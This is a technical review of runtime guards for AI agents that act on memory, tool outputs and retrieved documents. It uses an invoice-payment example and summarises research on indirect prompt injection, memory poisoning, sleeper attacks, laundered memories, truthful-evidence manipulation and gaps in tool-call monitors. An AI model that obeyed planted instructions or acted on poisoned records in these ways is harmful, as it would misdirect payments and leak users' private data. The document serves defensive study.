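# Runtime guards for AI agents that act on memory, tool outputs and retrieved documents

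## How an agent reads, remembers and acts

A runtime guard is software that examines each action an AI agent proposes and allows, holds or refuses it before it takes effect. The agent consists of a large language model, which produces text in response to text, and ordinary software called the harness, which runs the model in a loop. The model proposes tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and fill in its parameters. The harness carries out these calls, builds the text that the model reads and stores whatever the agent keeps for later.

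Guards matter most for consequential actions, which are tool calls whose effects outside the conversation are hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to a customer. Before such a call, an agent has usually read material such as emails, search results, replies from other tools and its own notes from earlier sessions. Anything in this material that bears on whether or how to act is evidence, whether or not it is true. Other people can write or alter much of this evidence, and it can go out of date, so an agent with the same model and instructions can pay the right account in March and the wrong one in April.

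### One pass of the loop

Suppose a clerk asks a company's accounts agent to pay invoice 1042 for 48,200 euros. The supplier's bank account is in the agent's memory and the invoice is in an email. The agent gets the payment policy by searching company documents, and it uses a tool to access the supplier register.

The harness starts by building a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt is a list of items: standing instructions, tool definitions, a description of the working environment and, at the end, the user's message. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should carry. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends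 the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

For the invoice, this might take five calls: one each to open the memory file, read the email, search for the policy, query the register and pay. That would be a short run. The developer documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes an example of a small bug fix that takes four turns. A complex task can chain dozens of tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

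Codex resends the whole conversation with every query, as Bolin explains, so the model's only record of the run is that text. The clerk's request, the email and the register's reply all reach it as parts of one long document. They are labelled differently, but a sentence in the email worded like an instruction is still in the same text as the real instructions.

That text also has a maximum length, the context window. When a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the list of items with a shorter list that represents what has happened so far. An early version replaced the list with a summary written by the model. An agent that pays an invoice at the end of a long session may therefore be working from a condensed account of it rather than the invoice itself.

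### Memory and retrieval

An agent can save some of what passes through the loop in persistent memory, which consists of records that it keeps between sessions and reads again later. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a simple version, a directory of files. The model requests an operation (view, create, replace, insert, delete or rename), and the developer's application performs it on storage that the developer controls. Switching the tool on also adds an instruction to the prompt for the model to look through the directory before doing anything else. In the invoice case, the model saved the supplier's account number in a note during an earlier session and reads that note in today's session.

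The harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically loads two kinds of memory at the start of every conversation: instruction files that people write, and notes that the model has written from a user's corrections. Anthropic describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a developer has to use a hook, which is code that the harness runs before the tool.

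*Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent state by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), explains why memory changes the safety problem. For an agent that resets after each task, the safety argument only has to show that the agent behaves well in one episode, given a clean prompt and tool calls the user has authorised. An agent that keeps state can act on a record from months ago that nobody has looked at since. In one of the survey's examples, a stored preference silently sets the default arguments of a tool call. The supplier's account number works the same way, because the clerk's request doesn't mention a bank account.

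Retrieval means searching a store of documents or memories and placing the results in the model's context. The store may hold thousands of passages, but the model reads only the few that the search ranks highest, so the search determines which paragraph of the payment policy the model sees. *MemGuard* (2026), a system for managing agent memory, inserts a block of text ahead of the task with up to five useful records from earlier work, up to two summaries and up to two warnings about past failures. The block opens by advising the model to check that a memory's conditions apply, not to treat memory as ground truth, and to drop a memory when current observations contradict it. The advice is sound, but it is only text for the model to read and cannot stop a tool call.

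### What settles whom to pay, how much, and who approves

To pay the invoice, the model has to write a call to the payment tool with an account number and an amount, and work out whether a person must approve the payment first. The items it has read affect these points as follows.

| Item | How it reaches the agent | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | The clerk types it | Which invoice to pay, and the sum to expect |
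| The supplier's bank account | A note in persistent memory | Whom to pay: the account that receives the money |
| Invoice 1042 | An email that the agent opens | How much is due, and to which supplier |
| The payment policy | A search over company documents | Whether the payment needs approval |
| The supplier register | A tool call | Whom to pay: a second source for the account |

A second person must approve the payment if the invoice amount exceeds the limit set in the policy, so an error in either figure can lead the agent to skip approval. The account number can come from the memory note or the register, and nothing in the loop forces the model to check the register if the note already gives a number.

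Once the model has written the call, the harness receives an account number and an amount, with no indication that the account number came from an old note and the amount from an email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, distinguishes between influencing a decision and justifying it. A tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. Here, the note explains why the money goes to a particular account, but it may not be a good reason to send the money there.

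### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection exploits the single stream of text. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, shared document, email or other content that the agent will read while doing a task for someone else. The attacker needs no access to the agent. In the accounts case, the attacker would only need to send an invoice containing an instruction, in white type, for any AI system processing it to record a new bank account for the supplier and pay there. If the model also saves the new number to persistent memory, the false record can affect later sessions, which is one form of memory poisoning.

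*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which presents a harness built around permissions, points out that tools make hijacked instructions more dangerous. While a hijacked instruction in a chatbot changes what the model writes, one in an agent can trigger file operations, database updates or transfers of data between systems.

Researchers usually report the results of such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. If 30 of 200 doctored invoices led to a payment into the attacker's account, the rate would be 15 percent. But the definition of the goal varies between studies. One study may count every run in which the model proposes the fraudulent payment, while another counts only the runs in which the payment goes through, so their figures for the same agent would differ. This difference matters when a guard is in place, because a working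 guard lowers the second figure but may not change the first.

### Where a guard sits

The natural time for a guard to act is after the model proposes an action and before the harness executes it. Anthropic's hooks run at this point and can intercept, modify or block a tool call. Anthropic says that when a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guard's job more generally as assessing each proposed action in the context of the steps so far and intervening before an unsafe one executes.

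Many production harnesses use a second language model to review proposed commands, according to *Tether* (2026). Others rely on ordinary code, including code that developers derive from a company's written policies. *Agenra* (2026) describes a code-based guard whose checks run in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their programs. The application installs the guard's rules, and no tool response can rewrite them. The guard consumes each approval before the tool runs, so an agent cannot use one approval for two payments. It does not check whether the person was right to give the approval.

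Training a model to refuse harmful requests and having it criticise its own plan do not replace a guard. Refusal training changes how the model tends to respond. This helps when the request itself is harmful, but paying suppliers is the accounts agent's job, and the payment is wrong only if the account number is wrong. *Think Before You Act* (2026) notes that Self-Refine and Reflexion, two well-known methods of self-critique, give the agent a chance to revise but do not by themselves check a consequential call against a policy before it executes.

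A chat filter checks the messages that pass between user and model. It would let through "I have paid invoice 1042" even if the agent had paid the wrong account, because the sentence itself contains nothing harmful.

Logging is useful because it records what the agent did. One threat Jin and colleagues list is that nobody can determine afterwards which tool call caused a failure, and they address it with structured audit records. For the invoice, a log would show where the 48,200 euros went, but only after the money was gone.

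### The reference monitor

The idea of checking every action before allowing it is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might write a hostile program. It built on the concept of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells.

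Anderson made three demands of any such mechanism:

- Nobody may be able to tamper with it, because a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must invoke it every time. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same demands.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works correctly in all cases.

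His example of failure was GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, though, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, and this violated the requirement for constant checking. The operating system as a whole was also unfit to be the monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

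Designers of agent guards have adopted the same three demands, with mixed success. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims that its guard, ARM, meets all of them. ARM is the only route between the model and the tool server, it runs in a separate process whose rules the agent cannot edit, and it applies four layers of fixed checks, any of which can deny a call. ARM is the only route in the deployment that the paper assumes, but real harnesses often have more than one. By Bolin's account, the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the level of tool calls detects only the actions that an agent declares, so it misses a network connection opened by a script that the agent runs. *Kairos* therefore places its monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment,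 where all input and output must pass.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) is franker than most papers about the other two demands. Its monitor checks every tool call without using a language model to decide, but the paper concedes that the protection against tampering is only partial and that the part small enough to verify is a text matcher that an adversary can bypass. A second language model acting as judge can check every action and run in its own process, but it is hard to see how it could ever be tested completely.

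A guard that met all three could still let the wrong payment through. Anderson's matrix records whether a program may use a resource, and the accounts agent may use the payment tool, so the matrix permits the call. It does not record whether the account number in this particular call belongs to the supplier. According to *Kairos*, whether an action is authorised often depends on where its inputs came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that it cannot specify in advance. A monitor that can answer only yes or no must then lean towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

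## Why the evidence behind an action can change

Whether the agent should pay invoice 1042 into a given account depends on records that other people keep, and these can change after developers have tested the agent. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) see this as a general difference between agents and ordinary programs. An agent's behaviour depends on its prompts, tools, memories and plans, and the agent may revise some of these while it runs. Tests before deployment therefore cover only the memories and documents that existed at the time.

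### The mutable evidence surface

Suppose an agent proposes an action at time *t*. An item of evidence bears on the action if changing or removing it could change whether the agent acts or what it puts in the tool call. The action's mutable evidence surface is the set of all such items that the agent may consult and that can be added to, altered, withheld or left to go stale before *t*. For example, a supplier register belongs to the surface even in a run where the agent never queries it, because a query could have changed the account number in the call.

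Three questions help identify how an item could go wrong: who could have written it, who could have changed it since, and whether the fact it records may have changed. The answers for the invoice might be as follows.

| Item | Who could have written it | Who could have changed it since | Could the fact have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | The clerk | Nobody, unless the harness compacts the session | Only if the clerk cancels the order |
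| The note with the supplier's account | The agent, from any text it had read | The agent in a later session, or anyone with access to the memory files | Yes, if the supplier moves banks |
| Invoice 1042 | Anyone who can email the agent | Nobody, once it has arrived | Yes, if the supplier corrects the amount |
| The payment policy | Anyone who can add to the document store | Anyone who can edit the store | Yes, if the company sets a new limit |
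| The supplier register | The staff who maintain it | The same staff, or whoever runs the tool that returns the entry | Yes, and the entry is wrong until someone updates it |

The clerk's request is the most stable item, and the memory note is the least stable. The agent wrote the note, but the material it used could have come from anyone, and the note may contain no trace of its source.

### Four defects

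A forged record is false from the start because someone planted it. In the accounts case, an attacker's bank account would be stored as the supplier's. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a simulated online shop, where an attacker had planted a false product ID in an earlier conversation. When the user later asked the agent to remove a discontinued product, the agent chose the right tool but used the attacker's ID, so the deletion targeted the wrong product.

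A stale record was correct when it was written but no longer is. If the supplier moved banks last month, the note in memory is now wrong even though nobody has changed it. Checking who wrote the note, or comparing it with an earlier copy, would not reveal the error. The agent would have to consult a source that reflects the change, such as an up-to-date register. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary written months ago can also override newer evidence because the search ranks it higher.

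A record can also be genuine and accurate but not apply. Say the document store holds two payment policies. The old one requires a second approval above 50,000 euros, and its replacement, in force since January, requires one above 25,000. If the search returns the old policy, the agent pays 48,200 euros without a second approval. The old policy is out of force. Unlike in the stale bank account example, the company's own systems already record the change. A record is out of scope if it was meant for another case, such as a one-time permission to pay a different, urgent invoice from the same supplier without approval.

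A laundered record is an outsider's claim that now looks like the agent's or the user's own. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a web page that tells the reader to resume a certain workflow when setting up a monitor. The model summarises the page for its memory and saves the workflow as one of the user's. In the accounts case, an email with new bank details becomes a note reading "Supplier's account" followed by the number. Rewriting removes the source and any suspicious wording, so a filter that searches the note for signs of an attack has little to find. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) also uses the term memory laundering for summaries that carry contaminated material into later use.

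In tests based on banking, travel and office tasks, Xu, Xiao and colleagues found that 95.8 to 100 percent of the summaries presented outside content as user history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The models that wrote them were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and their prompt asked for helpful memories but did not ask them to track sources. The rate could be much lower for a large model with a more careful prompt.

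These defects can overlap. The laundered bank account is probably forged too, although the supplier may really have changed banks and announced it by email. In that case the note would be correct, but the agent would have no record of why it should believe it.

### An experiment on records that no longer apply

*Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a memory's content stays the same but the information about whether to use it becomes incorrect. The paper treats each memory as content plus a governance state, which marks the memory as current, superseded or deleted, for example. Ordinary software uses the governance state to decide which memories enter the model's context.

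The researchers took 731 questions from three existing benchmarks. LongMemEval uses long conversations in which facts change, Memora uses personal records with deletions, and OAKS-Novel uses novels in which the answer to a question changes as the story unfolds. They then introduced four kinds of fault:

- They removed the governance state.
- They made an outdated version count as the current one.
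- They inverted a decision about whether a memory was valid.
- They let incompatible states stand side by side.

Not every fault made sense for every question, so this produced 2,080 question-fault pairs. Each pair had a correct version, a corrupted version and a version with the correct state restored. The question, stored content, prompt and model stayed the same across all three versions. Six models answered, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

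One question asked for a user's current to-do items, and the store held two. When the researchers removed one item's governance state, the software left that item out, so the model saw only the other. By the study's automatic scoring, all six models answered correctly at first, failed with the corrupted state, and answered correctly again after the repair.

The faults changed what the model saw in 96.25 percent of the 2,080 pairs. The best evidence of their effect on answers comes from 298 matched sets that Liu and colleagues scored with methods close to the benchmarks' own. On LongMemEval, correct answers fell from 70.9 to 30.4 percent, and restoring the state recovered 39.2 of the 40.5 points lost. On Memora, where the score is higher when a model uses valid memories and leaves out forgotten ones, the score fell from 67.1 to 36.5 out of 100, and restoring the state recovered 26.2 points.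 These sets were not a random sample, so the size of the drop may differ on the full set of questions.

The average drop across the full set was 27.6 points, but this figure comes from an automatic scorer that agreed with separate judgments on only 60 of 96 LongMemEval answers. By the same scorer, treating an outdated version as current caused the largest drop, between 32 and 58 points for each model. Liu and colleagues call this fault "stale", but most such records are out of force in the sense used here, because the store also contains the newer version.

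The experiment's design explains part of the result. The prompt limited the models to the supplied context, so a model could hardly list a to-do item it had never received. The repair used the correct state from the benchmark, which a working system would have to find. The models also answered questions rather than taking actions. Still, the stored content was identical in the correct and corrupted versions, so a guard checking only that content would have passed both. In the accounts case, it would pass both payment policies because each is a genuine company document.

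### What persistence adds

An agent with persistent memory can act on false evidence weeks after it was planted. Suppose the agent reads a forged email in March and saves the account number in it. The agent makes no payment then, so a guard that watches payments has nothing to stop. In April a clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the agent reads its note and pays that account. The April session contains only an honest request, a routine memory read and an ordinary call to the payment tool.

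Li and colleagues call this a sleeper attack, which they define as an attack that is planted in one interaction and achieves the attacker's goal in a later one. The later request may be unrelated to the earlier one, and a defence that inspects only what the agent observes during the later request may miss the attack. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) makes the same point about filters that check one turn at a time, since the agent may write a harmful file in one turn and read it much later, after a restart or during a scheduled task.

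In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack plants a false record and, separately, how often the agent acts on the record once it is there. Multiplying the two rates gives the probability that an attack succeeds. If a third of attempts plant a record and the agent acts on half of those, one attempt in six succeeds. That calculation covers a single later session, and the same record can do harm again in the next. Over five later sessions, each with a fresh agent, the researchers found no steady decline in how often planted records took effect. The files stayed the same, so each session started from the same false record.

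In an example from Xu, Wang and colleagues, an email leads an agent to add a "weekly tracking" task to its own list of scheduled jobs. A timer later wakes the agent with no user present, and the agent sends private data to the attacker. They note that the agent reads and acts on a planted entry exactly as it does on a legitimate one.

A check in the later session can still help if the action itself looks odd. One of the five models, GLM-5, never examined its memory for planted entries, but it asked for confirmation when a note told it to send data to an address that looked external. This stopped some attacks but also hindered some legitimate work. A fraudulent bank account number is harder to spot because it looks much like any other.

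### Injection, hallucination and poisoned training data

Indirect prompt injection is one way to change the evidence, but planted evidence need not contain an instruction. A filter that searches for commands would miss a planted account number, because it is only a fact for the model to use. In experiments by Li and colleagues, attacks that corrupted facts succeeded more often on average than attacks that planted instructions.

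Hallucination is different because the false claim has no outside source. If the model invents an account number, no item on the mutable evidence surface contains it, so correcting the records won't help. But if the agent saves the invented number to memory, it will read the number as evidence in the next session. Wang and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which a model derives a claim from a real source that does not support it.

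Unlike poisoned training data, a poisoned memory leaves the model's weights unchanged, so two copies of the same model can pay different accounts because their notes differ. Deleting the false note removes the cause, unless the agent has copied the account number elsewhere. Ding and colleagues list adaptation without retraining as a benefit of persistent state, but the same mechanism lets a false record change what the agent does.

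### Two hard cases

An attacker can mislead an agent by drawing its attention to a true record. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a single sentence to evidence from which a model had already drawn the right conclusion. The sentence was meant to follow from that evidence without stating a conclusion. In a code review, they added that the program wrote to a buffer within its bounds. The model then judged the code safe with 0.98 confidence, although the code still contained an unrelated HTML injection flaw.

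Their simplified model of the decision shows how one sentence can change the answer. Suppose the right answer leads its rival by a margin *m*, and one step of reasoning contributes *d* to that lead. A sentence that weakens the step by a fraction *f* reduces the lead to *m* − *fd*, so the answer flips once *fd* exceeds *m*. When the evidence is finely balanced, *m* is small, so even a small, truthful qualification can flip the answer.

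With up to ten tries per question, such sentences overturned more than half of the initially correct answers on average. Language models acting as judges found fabricated facts in only 2.6 to 11.9 percent of the sentences, depending on the setting, so a fact-check would have let most of them through. The tasks were medical questions and code review, but the same could happen with a payment. If the policy exempts invoices under an approved purchase order from a second approval, an attacker could quote this rule accurately in an email, and the agent might skip the approval even though no such order covers invoice 1042.

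The quotation belongs to the mutable evidence surface because someone added it to what the agent reads. But it has none of the four defects, since it is true, current, in force and openly from the email's sender. Those defects describe single records, while the problem here is which records the agent notices. *Lying with Truths* (2026) automates this kind of deception, with one model drafting a story from true fragments, another choosing their order and a third testing whether the result misleads. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) distinguishes the truth of each fragment from the support that the fragments give together. A guard that verified each record separately would miss this kind of attack.

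Shared memory can lead an agent to a wrong action without any attacker. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study agents that serve several people from shared memory in *No Attacker Needed*, where information that is valid for one user can silently spoil the result for another. For example, a colleague in Vienna might correctly tell the agent which account the supplier uses for Austrian orders. If the agent then pays a Berlin invoice into that account, it has used a correct record outside its scope. If the colleague instead mistypes a digit of the account number, the record is false from the start, as a forged one would be.

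Both mistakes fit the definition, which does not mention intent. Intent does affect how hard the problem is to fix, because an attacker may reword a false record until it passes a check, while a colleague would probably correct the number when asked. But the colleague is allowed to write to the shared memory, so a guard that checks only who wrote the record would let the mistyped number through.

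## What planted memories and observations do in experiments

Published success rates for attacks on agent memory run from 0 to almost 99 percent, sometimes for versions of the same attack. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count as success. A planted record does harm only if the harness stores it, a later search returns it, and the model acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all three happen. Other studies report the stages separately, so a rate of 98 percent may describe only storage. In the accounts case, that would mean the attacker's bank account was in the agent's notes 98 times out of 100, but the company might have paid it less often.

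### Attacks by an ordinary user

Earlier attacks on agent memory often required the attacker to edit the store directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could plant records only by asking questions. The attack, MINJA, targets agents that store each question with the reasoning used to answer it and retrieve similar records as examples for new tasks. The attacker's questions lead the agent to write misleading reasoning, which the harness saves as a record of past work. When someone else asks about the same subject, the search returns the bad example and the model copies its logic.

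In one test, the attacker tried to make a medical-records agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. Other tests swapped drugs, products in a simulated web shop, or answers in a multiple-choice exam. The main tests used GPT-4 or GPT-4o in six combinations of agent, model and dataset, with nine swaps in each. For each swap, the attacker sent 10 or 15 questions, mixed with 30 or 50 unrelated honest ones. The researchers then asked the agent 10 or 30 new questions.

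On average, agents produced the misleading reasoning for 98.2 percent of the attacker's questions and 76.8 percent of new questions. The rate for new questions ranged from 57.0 percent for swapped patients in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to 98.9 percent for GPT-4o in the web shop. An attack counted as successful if the response contained the attacker's reasoning, a looser test than checking that the agent bought the wrong product.

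MINJA also requires all users to share one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common, and that where memories are separate an attacker could still hijack a user's account. But hijacking an account is much harder than asking the agent questions. If only one clerk can use the accounts agent, an outsider would have to reach it another way, such as by email.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, doubted that the attack would work as well on a system already in use. They repeated it on a health-records agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. After they added six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67 percent and 0 percent.

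The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, the search mostly stopped returning the planted records. With Llama, close to 100 percent of injections still succeeded, but the researchers think the model followed the legitimate examples instead.

The experiment used only one pair of patients, one question and 50 wordings of the attack. The attacker sent only two questions per attempt, far fewer than in the original study. The search was also unusual because it ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. By that measure, a record naming only the targeted patient was closer to the question than a planted record naming two patients. A search by meaning might rank them differently. When the search returned ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38 percent for GPT-4o-mini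 and 27.27 percent for Llama.

Dong and colleagues had also varied the number of honest records, though theirs were unrelated to the targeted patient or product. Increasing the number from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III from 68.9 to 31.1 percent. On a second hospital database the rate fell only from 95.6 to 88.9 percent, and in the web shop it barely changed. The researchers suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similarly worded, so honest records crowd out the planted ones.

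The two studies suggest that honest records help when they closely resemble the question, and that a large memory alone may not give much protection. Sunil and colleagues expect the millions of records in a real hospital to make the attack very hard. That may be true for a patient with a long history, but a new patient has few records to compete with a planted one. The same is true of a supplier that the accounts agent has never paid.

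*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, needed the same text stored hundreds of times, so removing duplicates from memory would be enough to defeat it.

### Three records among 300

In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker direct access to the memory store but allowed only three planted records beside 300 genuine ones. Each task gave the agent a cautious tool, such as one that inspects a server's logs, and a risky but legitimate one, such as one that shuts the server down. The planted records were disguised as a technical fact, a report of a past incident and a company policy, and did not tell the agent which tool to use.

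The researchers tested ten models on three benchmarks, with 600 tasks per benchmark. Depending on the model and benchmark, the agent chose the risky tool in 50.5 to 85.9 percent of tasks. The abstract leads with the top figure, which comes from Claude Opus 4.1 on a single benchmark. Averaged over the ten models, the rates were about 78, 75 and 59 percent on the three benchmarks.

Strong models show these results too. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 85.9 percent on one benchmark, compared with 78.6 percent for the far smaller Llama 3 8B. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

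In one test, the attack succeeded 78.6 percent of the time when the three planted records were of different types, but 59.4 percent when all three were of the same type. Zhang and colleagues think that a fact, an incident and a policy pointing the same way look like independent confirmation, although one attacker wrote all three. A guard that counts the records supporting an action could make the same mistake.

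The test conditions favoured the attacker, who knew exactly how the memory software rewrites records before storing them and could rehearse on a copy. Planting the records through conversation instead of writing them directly lowered the success rate by an average of 9.9 points in tests with four models. When the store grew to 2,000 legitimate records, the success rate fell to 43.1 percent, which is still high for three planted records that nobody had touched since. The tests also ended when the agent chose a tool, so no later step or human reviewer could catch the error.

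The design of the store also affects the outcome. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that stores that keep incoming text whole were the most vulnerable. Summarising the text weakened attacks somewhat, and splitting it into separate facts weakened them more. Xu, Xiao and colleagues, however, found that summaries present outside content as the user's own history. Both findings can be true, because a summary may drop some planted material and hide the source of the rest. Tool results and messages from other agents also corrupted behaviour more often than users' own input did.

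According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), storing and retrieving a lot helps agents with long tasks but also exposes them to poisoning. Developers who make an agent remember less to protect it could therefore make it worse at those tasks.

### Planted documents and later sessions

An attacker who can neither use an agent nor reach its memory can still try to influence it by publishing a document that a user may later give it. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested this attack on two agent harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*. A user gave the agent a document and asked a question about it. The document contained a hidden standing rule designed to make the agent leak private information during a later, ordinary task, such as creating a calendar event. The test used 360 documents, which were plain text, images and PDFs.

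Both harnesses ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max, so the results for Claude Code are weak evidence of how it would perform with Anthropic's own models.

The rule reached persistent memory in 66.9 percent of attempts on Claude Code and 73.7 percent on OpenClaw. In later sessions, the agent leaked information 81.7 percent of the time on Claude Code and 55.5 percent on OpenClaw. Claude Code's leak rate is higher than the rate at which the rule reached memory, so it evidently covers only sessions in which the rule was already there. Multiplying the two rates puts the success rate of the whole attack at roughly 55 percent on Claude Code and 41 percent on OpenClaw.

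How often the agent stored the rule depended heavily on the document's format. On OpenClaw, it stored the rule from 99.4 percent of plain-text documents but only 54.5 percent of images. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because plain text goes straight into the task, while an image or PDF usually has to pass through a tool, whose output the agent is more likely to treat as untrusted.

They also tested whether harmless activity would weaken the attack. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about one, three or five clean documents before the task that should trigger the rule. After five documents, the attack's success rate was lower than at the start in all eight combinations of harness and task, by 3.3 to 36.7 percentage points, and the average fell from about 80 to 67 percent. They report no consistent decrease, and the rate did go up and down along the way.

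The rates move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests 30 trials per combination, so the smallest drops would each amount to a single trial. The largest drop, from 86.7 to 50.0 percent, was for filling in forms on Claude Code. It seems that the rule usually survived but some tasks became less likely to trigger it.

Delay also makes attacks harder to detect. An article in Stuff, a South African technology site, describes a study of 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks by a researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They followed each agent over time and compared chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass evaluations that tested one step at a time, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some agents looked more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next,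 before the attack developed, so a guard that became less strict after a few normal-looking steps would have misjudged them.

The article names no models and gives no success rates. It is useful evidence about when such attacks become visible, but it doesn't show how often they work.

### Changing what the agent learns from

So far the attacker has planted text or misleading reasoning. An attacker might also try to influence the lessons that many agents draw from past tasks and save as memories. Suppose the accounts agent reviews its last twenty payments to work out when it needs approval. If it sees accurate records of only the small ones, which needed no approval, it may conclude that no payment needs it.

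Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, compared five ways of corrupting a memory. In the first, they wrote the false lesson into memory themselves. In the others, the agent drew its own lesson from a set of past experiences, and the researchers changed what it had to work with:

- They replaced some real experiences with fabricated ones.
- They kept the experiences real but changed the context that showed where a lesson applied.
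- They kept a misleading selection from a fixed pool of real experiences.
- They kept the same real experiences but had the agent process them in a different order.

The benchmark has 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the poisoned memory replaced a right answer with the attacker's.

| Model | Planted text | Fabricated experiences | Changed context | Misleading selection | Changed order |
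|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.7 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1 | 71.8 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.6 | 78.5 | 71.3 | 84.3 | 95.1 |

A model that resisted planted text could still be misled in other ways. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected most of the planted text but got about half the questions wrong when it had learned from a misleading selection of experiences. The last three columns involve no false experiences, and the errors in the selection cases came from what the selection left out. When Claude Sonnet 5 could learn from the full pool instead, its share of right answers on these questions rose from 47.6 to 93.7 percent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rose from 28.8 to 96.2 percent.

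The rates depend on the form of the question. When the models answered in their own words, Claude Sonnet 5's rate for planted text was 58.0 percent, compared with 20.4 percent in the other format, although the two formats used partly different questions. The researchers also chose the selection and order themselves, which an outsider might not be able to do in a working product. Pan and colleagues say they did not measure attack cost or success in deployed systems.

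They counted only questions that a model got right both with a clean memory and with no memory. This sensibly avoids blaming the attack for mistakes the model would have made anyway, but it leaves out cases where only memory holds the answer, such as the supplier's account number. An agent that cannot work out the right number has less reason to reject a false one.

Access to another source can change the result. In a Stanford course project, *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that learned to plant records that looked credible and ranked high in searches. The agent under attack could also get the true value from its tools, and it often gave that value even after seeing the false record. This is only a student project, but it shows how an attack can do very well at the first two stages and still mostly fail. The accounts agent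 would be in a similar position if it checked the supplier register before paying.

### How the defences did

Most of these studies also tested defences, with modest results. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any question that might be risky. On MIMIC-III it caught 123 of 135 attack questions but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. In the web shop it raised no false alarms but caught only 53 of 135 attack questions.

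Sunil and colleagues had software score each candidate memory for trustworthiness, relying partly on a language model's judgment. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, leaving the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were attacks. The score measured the model's confidence, which a well-worded attack could make very high.

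Zhang and colleagues did slightly better by having a separate language model audit the stored records, which reduced the attack's success rate from 78.6 to 54.9 percent. Filters that looked for odd phrasing did worse, as one would expect, because the planted records were written to read like normal ones.

In tests on MemForm with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five defences, A-MemGuard, lowered the average attack success rate from 58.8 to 50.6 percent, while a keyword filter made no difference. A-MemGuard looks for memories that disagree with the others. Nearly all of its benefit came from the changed-order cases, where the rate fell from 56.8 to 21.4 percent. It did not help against planted text and slightly worsened the results for misleading selections.

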